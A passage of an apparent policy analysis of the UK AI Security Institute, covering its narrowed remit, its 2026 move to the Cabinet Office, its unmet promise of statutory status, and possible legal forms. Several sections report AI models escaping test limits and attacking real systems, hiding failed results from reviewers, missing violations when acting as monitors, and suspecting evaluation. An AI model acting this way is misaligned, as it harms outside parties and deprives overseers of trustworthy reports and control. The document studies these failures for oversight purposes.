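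Other evidence does not fit this explanation well. The early tests already concentrated on similar risks in April 2024, so Kyle did not start that emphasis. Crime was his largest addition, but the AI Security Institute published only three posts on it in almost two years, and in mid-2026 did not include it among the seven examples of research on its website. The institute continued to study flattery by chatbots and emotional attachment to them, though neither is an obvious concern for the security services. It also published more of its results after the renaming than before, including results about foreign models that Kyle had said it could not discuss.

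The security explanation better explains which effects on society the institute kept studying. A minister can describe mass political persuasion, or the failure of AI in a power grid, as a threat to the country. Discrimination against job applicants is harder to describe that way because it harms one person at a time, however many people it happens to. The institute did not explain why bias failed the agenda's test of severe and widespread harm, even though a biased model used by thousands of employers would do widespread harm.

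### What companies allow the institute to see

The institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models, so one would expect it to study what they are willing to show it. Safeguards are an example, because companies benefit when testers find weaknesses that the companies can repair. Six posts in 2025 were about safeguards, including one on the institute's voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

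Limited access also restricts how thoroughly the institute can test. The Trends Report says that the institute often could not fine-tune companies' models (train them further for a particular task), so it might be underestimating what they could do. The founding plan to study harm to society using records of how people used AI ran into a similar difficulty, because companies hold most of those records.

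But a lack of access cannot explain why the institute stopped studying bias. Anyone can show a released model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether it prefers one group. The persuasion researchers didn't need unreleased models for most of their work, and nobody needs a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. Companies' decisions affected the depth and timing of the institute's work much more than its choice of subjects.

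### How much the advance of AI explains

If the institute was simply following the technology, its subjects should have changed when models did, whatever ministers were announcing. Its cyber work fits this pattern, as the nine posts in 2026 coincided with a jump in models' abilities. Two of them evaluated the models that had beaten the earlier trends. Posts on loss of control increased as companies gave models long tasks to do on their own. In March 2025 the institute had also expanded from measuring risks to working on remedies because, according to its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, protective measures were falling further behind what AI could do.

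Progress in AI also helps explain the research on persuasion and emotional support, since earlier chatbots did not converse well enough to raise these worries on the same scale. In the Trends Report, the institute said it looked for effects on society "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than more diffuse ones.

This explanation fails for bias. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected AI's existing harms, including bias, to increase as more people and organisations used the technology. Bias in a model's decisions is no less important when the model improves, particularly if employers and public services use it for more decisions. The institute also did not report that it had studied bias and found the problem solved.

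The advance of AI therefore best explains which research grew, and a political decision best explains why the institute ended any work on bias and began wider work on crime. Kyle's wish to reassure Washington explains the decision to drop bias as a topic better than pressure from companies does, because he kept the research that companies had more reason to fear. If the growth programme had any effect, it was probably on presentation, such as the omission of model names from the Trends Report. But the institute had a good security reason for leaving them out, and it named models freely in its cyber reports a few months later.

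### Who took over the work on bias

Kyle left the work on bias to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and DSIT's programme on AI assurance, but his letter did not mention a budget or any transfer of staff. The challenge ended within months. OpenAI alone contributed 12 times as much to the alignment grants as the challenge had paid out in total.

The assurance programme had more money, including the £11 million fund, but its purpose is to help businesses develop ways to check AI products, which may include checks for unfair treatment. It does not give anyone the job of examining each new frontier model before release, whereas the institute does this for cyber-attacks.

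The institute's own grants may have filled a little of the gap. In October 2024, when bias was still within its remit, it invited proposals on the wider effects of AI, and in April 2025 it announced 20 winners. Each grant was limited to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million. The institute said the programme aimed to make society more resilient to AI risks, and some of the projects may deal with discrimination. Its later Challenge Fund, also limited to £200,000 a project, concentrated on other problems but allowed proposals on any aspect of safe and secure AI.

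Universities and groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute can test released models for bias, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce anti-discrimination law. None of them has the institute's access to models before release, when a developer can still fix a fault before it affects anyone.

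## The 2026 break-up of the department and the move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026, Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, the department responsible for the assurance programme to which Kyle had handed the work on bias. He needed only an announcement to move the institute, because ministers had already abandoned their plan to give it a basis in law.

In its fact sheet of 22 July, the UK government said that Burnham wanted a stronger centre of government to serve as "the engine room for driving economic growth". It did not present the move as a way to resolve a conflict of interest. The institute left a department devoted to growth, but the work of promoting AI inside the state moved to the Cabinet Office with it.

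### Where DSIT's work went

On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the business and culture departments would divide much of DSIT between them. It was still unclear who would get the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website. The next day's fact sheet assigned it to the culture department, together with telecoms, online safety and disinformation.

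The business department took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its responsibilities now range from basic research to helping new companies grow. The Cabinet Office was to take over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption, and the institute.

The fact sheet did not mention the assurance programme, the Sovereign AI Unit or the AI Growth Zones by name. The last two fit most naturally in the business department, which would somewhat separate the institute from the officials who try to attract AI companies. But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has a post in both departments, so one minister still covers both the institute and the effort to attract AI companies.

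DSIT's planned assistant for GOV.UK, built on Anthropic's Claude, probably moved to the culture department with the digital service. If so, one secretary of state no longer oversees both that product and the AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models. This may be the clearest separation the break-up produced, though the government never gave it as a reason.

The Cabinet Office also has a conflict of interest, which it inherited from DSIT. It leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, which the fact sheet treated as urgent. If the institute found that a model used in most departments could easily be tricked into revealing confidential papers, the finding would embarrass the department that had urged everyone to use the model.

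### How far the transfer has gone

The fact sheet said that the institute "will move" but gave no date. By the autumn the Cabinet Office was acting as the institute's host. On 23 September it announced a senior appointment at the institute, and on 12 October it and the business department jointly issued Narayan's speech about the institute's work.

On 1 December, 19 weeks after the break-up became public, the page on the institute's website announcing the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still described the institute as part of the "Department of Science, Innovation and Technology". The old department's correct name was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

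The announcements leave it unclear whether the institute's money and staff have moved, which matters more than an outdated website. DSIT had asked Parliament for the institute's 2026–27 budget. After a reorganisation, governments normally correct such figures in revised estimates, which usually appear early in the new year. DSIT also held the allowance that let the institute hire specialists without the usual competition, so the Cabinet Office would need an equivalent. The institute has no statutory powers to transfer, which makes the move legally easier. Most likely, by early December 2026 political control had passed to the Cabinet Office but some of the administration had not.

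The break-up also made it less clear which parliamentary select committee should scrutinise the institute, since most committees follow a particular department. Chi Onwurah's science committee had followed DSIT. Liam Byrne's business committee published a report on AI safety in November. The Cabinet Office normally answers to a third committee, on public administration. All three could end up questioning the institute, or each could assume that another is watching its budget.

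### Who gives the orders now

Burnham put a new body, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, at the centre of government. It houses Number 10, the main Cabinet Office functions that serve ministers collectively, and the AI Taskforce. The UK government describes the Taskforce's purpose as running overall AI strategy and seeking to "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The description does not mention safety or security. Promoting AI was previously one department's job, and it now has a unit in the same office as Number 10.

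| Part of the new structure | Stated job in AI | Connection with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy and adoption across the civil service | New host department |
| AI Taskforce | Overall strategy, for growth and better public services | Its head, Oliver Ilott, used to oversee the institute's director; Jade Leung advises it on security |
| Minister for AI | Posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department | Speaks for the institute in public and to Parliament |
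| AI Cabinet Committee | Gaining the benefits of AI while managing it safely | None announced |

The institute is not formally part of the Taskforce. The fact sheet did not specify whether the institute's directors report to Ilott, to another Cabinet Office official or to someone in Number 10. This matters because Ilott now leads a unit meant to promote growth. If the directors still report to him, the old arrangement at DSIT has in effect continued.

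Narayan has a stronger position than a junior minister usually would. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September complaining about Matt Clifford's two posts, Onwurah congratulated Narayan on becoming minister for AI "attending Cabinet", which means joining the discussion without being a full member. Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, was a full member, but AI was only part of her job.

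Onwurah also asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan still presented safety as a way to encourage the use of AI.

By 12 October his emphasis had changed. In his speech at Imperial College London, Narayan called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and said he had a seat at the cabinet table because of the government's duty to keep the country safe. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He still talked about growth, but mostly as a benefit to protect. A speech commits a minister to little, and Narayan proposed no frontier AI law in the opening argument of this one. Still, an official deciding how bluntly to write to him would have read the speech as encouragement to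 be blunt.

Burnham announced the cabinet committee on 30 November and said he would chair it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, its task is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Such committees can settle policy for the whole government, so ministers may hear arguments for caution that could have been missed when one minister at DSIT was responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. However, cabinet committees meet in private, and the announcement did not list the members or give the institute's directors a place.

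### Jade Leung's two roles

Until the end of September 2026, Leung had two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

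Leung's position gives the Taskforce an adviser who knows in detail what the institute's tests have found. Without such an adviser, a growth unit could write a national strategy and ask the testers for comments only in the final week. But Leung's two roles could conflict. If the Taskforce wanted to promote a product that the institute distrusted, Leung would be expected to defend the institute's judgement after helping to shape the Taskforce's strategy.

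This overlap is milder than the one it replaced, because a vice-chair does not run tests. Her position is also less troubling than Clifford's, since neither of her government roles is with an AI company. But the institute has lost a full-time leader with an office in Number 10. In September the government promised to appoint a new adviser on AI "in due course", and that person may have no connection with the institute.

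### What the directors told the prime minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November. The next afternoon Burnham read two passages of their letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs, and Number 10 published all four pages.

According to Byrne's transcript, the directors wrote in the first passage that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go and whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement. In the second passage, they warned that AI could outpace human control.

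The rest of the letter was blunter. The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They feared that AI systems would do more of the work of developing AI just as people became less able to monitor those systems. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

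Faisal also reported the institute's findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. These results were awkward for OpenAI, which still had its agreement with the government and whose chief executive was due to speak to Burnham that week. A year earlier the institute had left companies' names out of its Trends Report.

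The directors were frank about the technology and the companies. But their warning suited Burnham's plans for the G20, and he told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter was dated the day before a scheduled hearing and was public the day after, so it looks as if it was written with publication in mind. That does not make it insincere, but neither of the passages Burnham read out asked his government to do anything.

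Burnham's use of the letter also shows how easily a politician's view can be mistaken for an adviser's. After reading the first passage, he added that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". This was his own judgement, as the directors had just called the matter highly uncertain. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed the phrase to the institute's letter. Anyone could correct the reporter's mistake by reading the published text, but this would have been much harder if Burnham had quoted from advice that stayed secret.

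Six days after the letter was published, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing, and ministers did not respond to the warning with a law. The directors' warning was read out in Parliament because of the access they had, but they did not gain the power to insist on seeing the next model.

### The July test and who checked it

The institute faced a harder test of its candour in the summer, when it had an embarrassing incident of its own to report. On 28 July, a week after the break-up became public, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Some of the AI agents in the test had begun acting against real people and organisations outside it. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of finding it, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

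The test consisted of 122 runs with several models, and agents overstepped in ten of them. If Anthropic used the same definition when it counted nine out of 43 for Mythos 5, the other models overstepped in one of their 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) said that nobody outside had been harmed.

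The institute published its first account a week after finding the problem, while the government was breaking up its host department. It could easily have asked for more time. But the agents had acted on the open internet and involved outsiders who could have gone public themselves, so keeping quiet would have been risky as well as wrong. The episode is therefore better evidence that the institute can publish quickly than that it would publish something it could have hidden.

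The institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work. The pause overlapped with the month when American companies withheld new models, so for part of September the institute was short of models and did not have permission to fully test those it had.

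To find out why the model had behaved this way, Järviniemi and colleagues then rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again with variations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems less often. The researchers advised testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe nothing is real.

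Two outside organisations were involved, and neither was a disinterested reviewer. The National Cyber Security Centre has the expertise, but it is another arm of government and part of GCHQ, from which the institute's interim director had come. It was also helping the institute improve its security, not judging who was at fault.

Anthropic separately analysed the model's conduct. Its interests were nearly the opposite of the institute's, because each could have limited the damage to its reputation by blaming the other. Anthropic could have argued that a careless test had provoked its model, but *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the company called the model's behaviour severe and dishonest. The two reached much the same conclusion despite their opposing interests, which makes it more believable than either account alone. But both October investigations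 were about the model. The institute was the main judge of whether its own managers should have approved the test in that form.

There is no public evidence that anyone independent of both the government and Anthropic reviewed the incident. Independent review matters because a company can miss some of its own accidents, as Anthropic did. Its search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the non-profit testing group, the company found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

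Just preparing to show the evidence to an outsider had exposed a gap. The institute had routinely given models internet access in its cyber tests, so it would be useful for an outside reviewer to check whether earlier tests had gone wrong unnoticed. Burnham's principles for the G20 include letting independent experts verify how developers manage risk, but he has not proposed the same for the institute, which handles the same models with some of their safeguards switched off.

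### Access to the prime minister and control by him

The institute's closeness to Burnham has brought it attention that DSIT could not have guaranteed. When Anthropic withheld a model in September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Davey could have asked the same question if the institute had still been in DSIT, but the White House had requested the refusal, and a prime minister has a better chance than a technology secretary of changing a president's mind. Washington reversed its request the following month, though it is not known whether Burnham's involvement made the difference.

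The Cabinet Office can also order other departments to act on a warning. After a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham asked the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, to commission a review of every department's defences. He believed the attackers had used AI tools. The institute, which knows how quickly models are getting better at such attacks, is now part of the Cabinet Office.

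The drawback is that the institute's timetable increasingly follows the prime minister's plans. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. Twenty days later the institute published a first list of the practices it considered most urgent and promised further details before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other governments.

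This is useful work, and the institute is well qualified to do it. It is also diplomacy, which rewards agreement, while testing sometimes requires the institute to tell a company that its product is unsafe. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute assured developers that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort. Burnham needs cooperation on his agreement from the same companies whose models the institute has to criticise. The extra money from the Budget should make it easier to do both jobs, but the hundred or so technical staff will have less time to run tests if they are also writing standards.

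The institute's leaders also have less room to appeal if someone tries to suppress a finding. Had a technology secretary tried, they might have got a hearing in Number 10, particularly while Leung worked there. Nobody in government outranks the prime minister, so if he tried, they would have to rely on other ministers in the new cabinet committee, the civil service's rules or Parliament.

On balance, the move has helped the institute so far. The prime minister reads its advice, publishes it and repeats it to MPs, and there is no sign that he has suppressed anything. But most of that benefit comes from Burnham's own interest in AI safety, and only some from the move itself. Leung already advised Keir Starmer while the institute was in DSIT. A successor who found the institute's warnings inconvenient could use the same short chain of command to ask for fewer letters.

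## The promise of a statutory arm's-length body, 2024 to 2026

Labour ministers first promised in July 2024 to give the institute a basis in law. At various times they said it would have a permanent remit, that it would be independent, and that it would become a statutory body. They tied these changes to a bill on frontier AI companies, and more than two years later the government had still not introduced the bill.

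### From binding rules to a statutory body

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers were more cautious when they set out their plans for new laws in the King's Speech of 17 July. They said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers, but they did not list an AI bill for that session. Neither promise included any change to the institute.

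The institute became part of the plan on 26 July, when DSIT told Parliament in a written statement that the law would place it "on a statutory footing" and give it "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI". Such a law would have made it much harder for Kyle to redefine the institute's work in a speech, but would not by itself have made the institute independent of ministers.

In the same statement, DSIT also gave the new law an economic purpose, saying the proposals would "support growth and innovation by ending regulatory uncertainty for AI developers". They would create no new rules for AI users and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". DSIT said it would "shortly" consult industry, academics and civil society.

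Kyle went furthest in November 2024, at a Financial Times conference in the week of Donald Trump's election. He expected a law within the next year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Kyle was offering to give up day-to-day control of part of his department, an offer that was not in the July statement.

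DSIT made a narrower commitment in its January 2025 response to the Action Plan. It wrote that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body", where the earlier commitment had used "will", and it did not mention independence or arm's-length status. Many statutory bodies do operate at arm's length, and officials may have thought this too obvious to repeat. The new wording was stronger in one respect, because "statutory body" usually means an organisation that an Act creates, while July's "statutory footing" could have applied to a directorate.

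The promise had also become less prominent. Keir Starmer did not mention a frontier AI law in his foreword to the response, and the passage on regulation committed the government only to "set out its approach on AI regulation". The promise of a law was in a table of replies to the 50 recommendations, next to a promise to expand the institute's research. DSIT gave that entry a delivery date of "Spring 2025" but did not say whether the date applied to the institute's funding, the consultation or the new legal status.

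| Occasion | Promise about the institute | Promise about companies | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour manifesto, June 2024 | None | "Binding regulation" | No date |
| King's Speech, 17 July 2024 | None | "Requirements" on leading developers | No date |
| Written statement, 26 July 2024 | "Statutory footing" and "permanent remit" | Requirements on a small number of developers | Consultation "shortly" |
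| Kyle's remarks, November 2024 | Arm's-length body with "independence" | Voluntary testing agreements to become binding | Within a year |
| Action Plan response, 13 January 2025 | "Statutory body" | Law to provide "regulatory certainty" | "Spring 2025" |

Only Kyle's November version combined a new legal position for the institute, distance from ministers and binding duties on companies. Two months later, DSIT did not specify what companies would have to do.

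### How the bill slipped

DSIT did not hold the consultation in the months after July 2024 or in the spring of 2025. It did consult on copyright, another contested AI question, so it was capable of consulting the public on a difficult subject, and for frontier AI it either had not settled its proposals or did not want to publish them.

Kyle was still promising compulsory testing in February 2025. In June the Guardian reported that ministers planned a more comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, for the next session of Parliament. This delayed legislation by at least a year. Kyle left the department that September without holding the consultation.

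DSIT also changed its argument. In July 2024 it told Parliament that the most powerful models needed new requirements, but in City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* it insisted that existing rules already covered AI and could keep up with the technology. In practice, according to City AM, this meant relying on sector regulators. A medicines regulator can examine an AI product that diagnoses patients, but it has no general responsibility for a new frontier model before release. The argument also removed the need for the bill that was supposed to give the institute its legal status.

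The new parliamentary session that began in 2026 still brought no frontier AI law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, says that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute judges a model more dangerous than the company does.

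### Why it did not appear

The most direct evidence points to Washington. Anonymous Labour sources cited the Trump administration as the reason in February 2025, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt the institute's access to American models by asking two companies. Officials now fear that the institute could lose that access if the UK creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

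American pressure may explain why ministers gave up on the bill, but something else must have delayed them in the autumn of 2024. DSIT did not publish its proposals in the nearly six months between the July 2024 statement and Trump's inauguration, and Kyle made his most ambitious promise in the week Trump won. Ministers may have found it hard to write a law for a technology that was changing so quickly.

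Fear of deterring investment is a plausible reason for dropping the bill, but it is poorly documented, and no minister has given it on the record. Ministers publicly argued in 2024 that a law would attract business by ending uncertainty, and they repeated the argument in January 2025. They may have changed their minds as they began signing agreements with AI companies and competing for data centres. A company deciding where to build would probably prefer no new duties to even well-drafted ones.

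The copyright dispute accounts for part of the delay after the spring of 2025. Members of the House of Lords had repeatedly amended a separate data bill to protect writers and artists whose work AI companies use for training, and the government struggled to pass it. Ministers chose to add copyright to the frontier AI bill, although they could have kept the bill narrow, as they had promised in 2024. The addition turned a measure aimed at a few developers into one that publishers, musicians and technology companies would all want to change.

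By the autumn of 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was using copyright as a reason not to legislate at all. At Labour's conference he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

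Lawyers quoted by Breese disagreed with much of this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material may have to pay the owners damages but is unlikely to have committed a crime, and it can train lawfully if it buys licences. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

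The Getty case shows the limits of Narayan's argument. American and Chinese companies train most frontier models abroad and offer them to British customers. Even if copyright law prevented anyone from building such a model in Britain, it would not require a foreign developer to let the institute test one.

Changes of minister also caused delay. Kyle, who made the promises, was technology secretary for 14 months, long enough to hold a consultation. Liz Kendall had the job for about ten months before Burnham abolished it and the department that had promised the bill disappeared. Responsibility for AI policy then went to Narayan, the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. A new minister can drop a predecessor's plan without much embarrassment, particularly if it was never drafted.

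These explanations mostly concern rules for companies and are much weaker as reasons for keeping the institute a directorate. Investors and American developers have no obvious reason to mind whether its director answers to a board or to a senior official, provided the institute gets no new powers over developers. Copyright is unrelated to the institute's status. The institute probably did not become a statutory body because ministers had put that fairly uncontroversial change into a bill whose other contents were very controversial.

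They could have separated the two. A short bill would have needed time in Parliament, but they could have made the institute an arm's-length agency without legislation, as Burnham did with the OneGov Delivery Agency. He put the institute in the Cabinet Office instead, which suggests that he preferred to keep it close. Kyle and Kendall may have preferred to keep it in DSIT for the same reason. No published document records any of them explaining why they did not act on the institute's status alone.

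### What ministers say in December 2026

In September Liam Byrne, whose committee later published *Guardrails for growth*, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on the 23rd that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter about it the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but he had not said what would make a bill necessary, so the promise is compatible with his refusal to pass one for its own sake.

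Ministers have instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI risks. One possibility was a system for reporting near misses, incidents in which AI almost causes serious harm. The Cabinet Office added that the government would look at the danger of autonomous systems escaping human oversight.

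Later that month the government made a proposal that sounded much more ambitious. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that it had tabled a new clause covering AI companies anywhere in the world, which would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. If Parliament passes such a clause, the cyber-security bill will have brought the government closer to the binding rules of the 2024 manifesto than the promised AI bill ever did. The cyber-security bill was still in the House of Lords in October, however, and a power that ministers may choose to use is weaker than a duty on every developer to submit its models.

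Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected such a duty on 6 December because he feared losing access to foreign models. Constantin reported that, in the same BBC interview, he said proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. According to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

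Reynolds is right that Britain cannot control what companies build in California or China. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Governments do this with imported cars and medicines, but a company can decide that a market is not worth the trouble, and a frontier developer might give up the British market more readily than a car maker would. If one country cannot usefully regulate foreign AI companies, as Reynolds argued, it is also odd for the same government to seek the clause Smith described, which would let it inspect them wherever they are. Ministers may see the clause as a reserve power for emergencies, which would be less likely to provoke Washington than routine compulsory testing.

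In the week before Reynolds spoke, other senior figures had pressed for more. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Ministers could agree with her and still refuse to legislate, because testing could become the norm without a law.

The government does not seem to plan any change to the institute's legal status. Narayan's October statement included a section on the institute headed "Independent testing of advanced AI", but he meant independent of the companies. He argued that government must keep "the expertise to understand their risks for itself", which is a reason to keep the institute inside government rather than separate it. The statement did not propose a statutory body or an arm's-length one, and it did not mention Kyle's promise of either.

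Ministers do not appear to have formally withdrawn that promise, but they face little pressure to honour it. Byrne's committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The second was the lack of legal powers to obtain models, and none concerned the institute's independence from ministers.

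## What each form of independence would change

Labour ministers spoke at different times of giving the institute a "statutory footing" and of making it a "statutory body" or an arm's-length body. British governments have standard forms for public bodies, and these phrases could have meant quite different ones. The forms differ in which controls a minister gives up and whether a later minister could take them back without Parliament's approval.

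### Four possible forms

The smallest change would leave the institute a directorate but write its purpose into an Act. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, a guide for departments, has no category for such a unit. The closest is an "office or taskforce", a team of civil servants that a minister sets up without legislation, usually for less than three years. Since a directorate is legally part of its department, Parliament would have to place any duty on the minister, such as a duty to maintain a unit that tests advanced AI. Officials would still decide which tests to run.

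An executive agency is a separately managed part of a department, with its own chief executive, targets and accounts. It is not legally separate from the department, and ministers can create one without an Act. *Public bodies*, the government's online guidance, gives the Met Office as an example. The Cabinet Office intends agencies to deliver services rather than advise on policy, so the form suits the institute's testing better than its briefings for ministers.

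A non-departmental public body (NDPB) works at arm's length from ministers, though within a strategic framework that ministers set. It normally has its own legal identity, and its staff are public servants but not civil servants. The Institute for Government considers NDPBs more independent of ministers than executive agencies. The Environment Agency is an NDPB, and a "statutory body" for AI would most naturally have been one too.

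A non-ministerial department is a government department without a minister of its own. Parliament usually approves its funding directly, so no host department can cut it. The Cabinet Office reserves this form for work where direct political oversight is unnecessary or inappropriate, and thinks it is rarely the best choice for a new body.

The table shows how each of the four forms of independence would affect a host department's controls. Where a control is marked "Act", a minister would have to go back to Parliament to change it.

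| Control | Directorate with a remit in law | Executive agency | NDPB created by an Act | Non-ministerial department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Act | Minister | Act; minister sets the strategic framework | Act if it has one, otherwise prime minister |
| Budget | Minister | Minister | Minister, usually as a grant | Treasury and Parliament |
| Appointing and removing the head | Officials | Minister appoints; civil service rules cover removal | Act sets the rules; minister normally picks the chair | Minister usually picks the board |
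| Pay | Civil service rules | Civil service rules | The body, within Treasury limits | Civil service rules |
| Publication | Minister, unless the Act requires reports | Minister | The body, within the Act | The body, within any Act |
| Name | Act, if it names the unit | Minister | Act | Act if it has one, otherwise prime minister |
| Abolition | Act | Minister | Act | Act if it has one, otherwise prime minister |
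| Choice of host or sponsor department | Prime minister | Prime minister | Prime minister | Prime minister |

The Food Standards Agency shows why a government might choose the last form. In the 1990s the agriculture ministry both promoted farming and oversaw food safety, and the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, badly damaged trust in that arrangement. In 1999 Parliament passed an Act that gave responsibility for food safety to a new non-ministerial department with a legal right to publish its advice to ministers. DSIT's two jobs were similar to the agriculture ministry's, but the food agency also inspects businesses and enforces rules, so it needed more distance from ministers than a research body does.

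None of the four forms protects the institute's budget. A minister could halve an NDPB's grant without amending its Act, and a chancellor could do much the same to a non-ministerial department.

An Act of Parliament would make publication easier to protect. It could require the institute to publish its results within a fixed time, let it withhold details only for security or confidentiality, and make it disclose when it had withheld something. The government could adopt the same rule now without an Act, but the next minister could drop it.

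### Which forms would have stopped the renaming or the move

An executive agency would have been no safer than a directorate in February 2025, because Kyle could still have renamed it and changed its priorities in the same speech. If an Act had named the institute, he would have needed Parliament's agreement to change its legal name, but not to give it a new trading name. Ministers did this in 2018, when they relaunched the Homes and Communities Agency, created by an Act of 2008, as Homes England.

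The remit mattered more than the name, and protecting it would have depended on how Parliament worded the Act. DSIT promised in July 2024 that the institute would have a permanent remit "to enhance the safety of AI". Kyle could have kept to that wording and still dropped bias, by arguing that discrimination was a matter of fairness rather than safety, or that weapons deserved more of the scientists' time. The Act would have prevented this only if it had listed effects on society among the things the institute must study.

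Even supporters of independence did not ask for such a list. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by staff of the think tank and academics, several of them at Oxford, proposed a remit centred on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. It left discrimination to existing regulators, which would get more money. But it warned against describing the AI institute's role "solely in national-security terms", and five months later Kyle came close to doing so.

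A government can also narrow the work of a body that has its own Act. In 2010 the coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the health department without amending the agency's 1999 Act. The agency kept its name, its board and its legal powers. A minister might likewise move a subject from the AI institute to another department, as Kyle moved bias to other parts of DSIT.

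No form of independence would have stopped Burnham from choosing a new department for the institute in July 2026. Acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", and any secretary of state can legally use them, so a prime minister can move a public body between most departments with little formality. A secretary of state does not normally head the Cabinet Office, so moving a statutory body there would probably have required an order to transfer the legal functions, which is much quicker than passing an Act.

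The institute's payroll, budget and hiring allowance all belonged to DSIT. If it had been a non-departmental public body, with its own staff and accounts, much less would have had to move, because only its sponsor would have changed.

### What ARIA's Act protects

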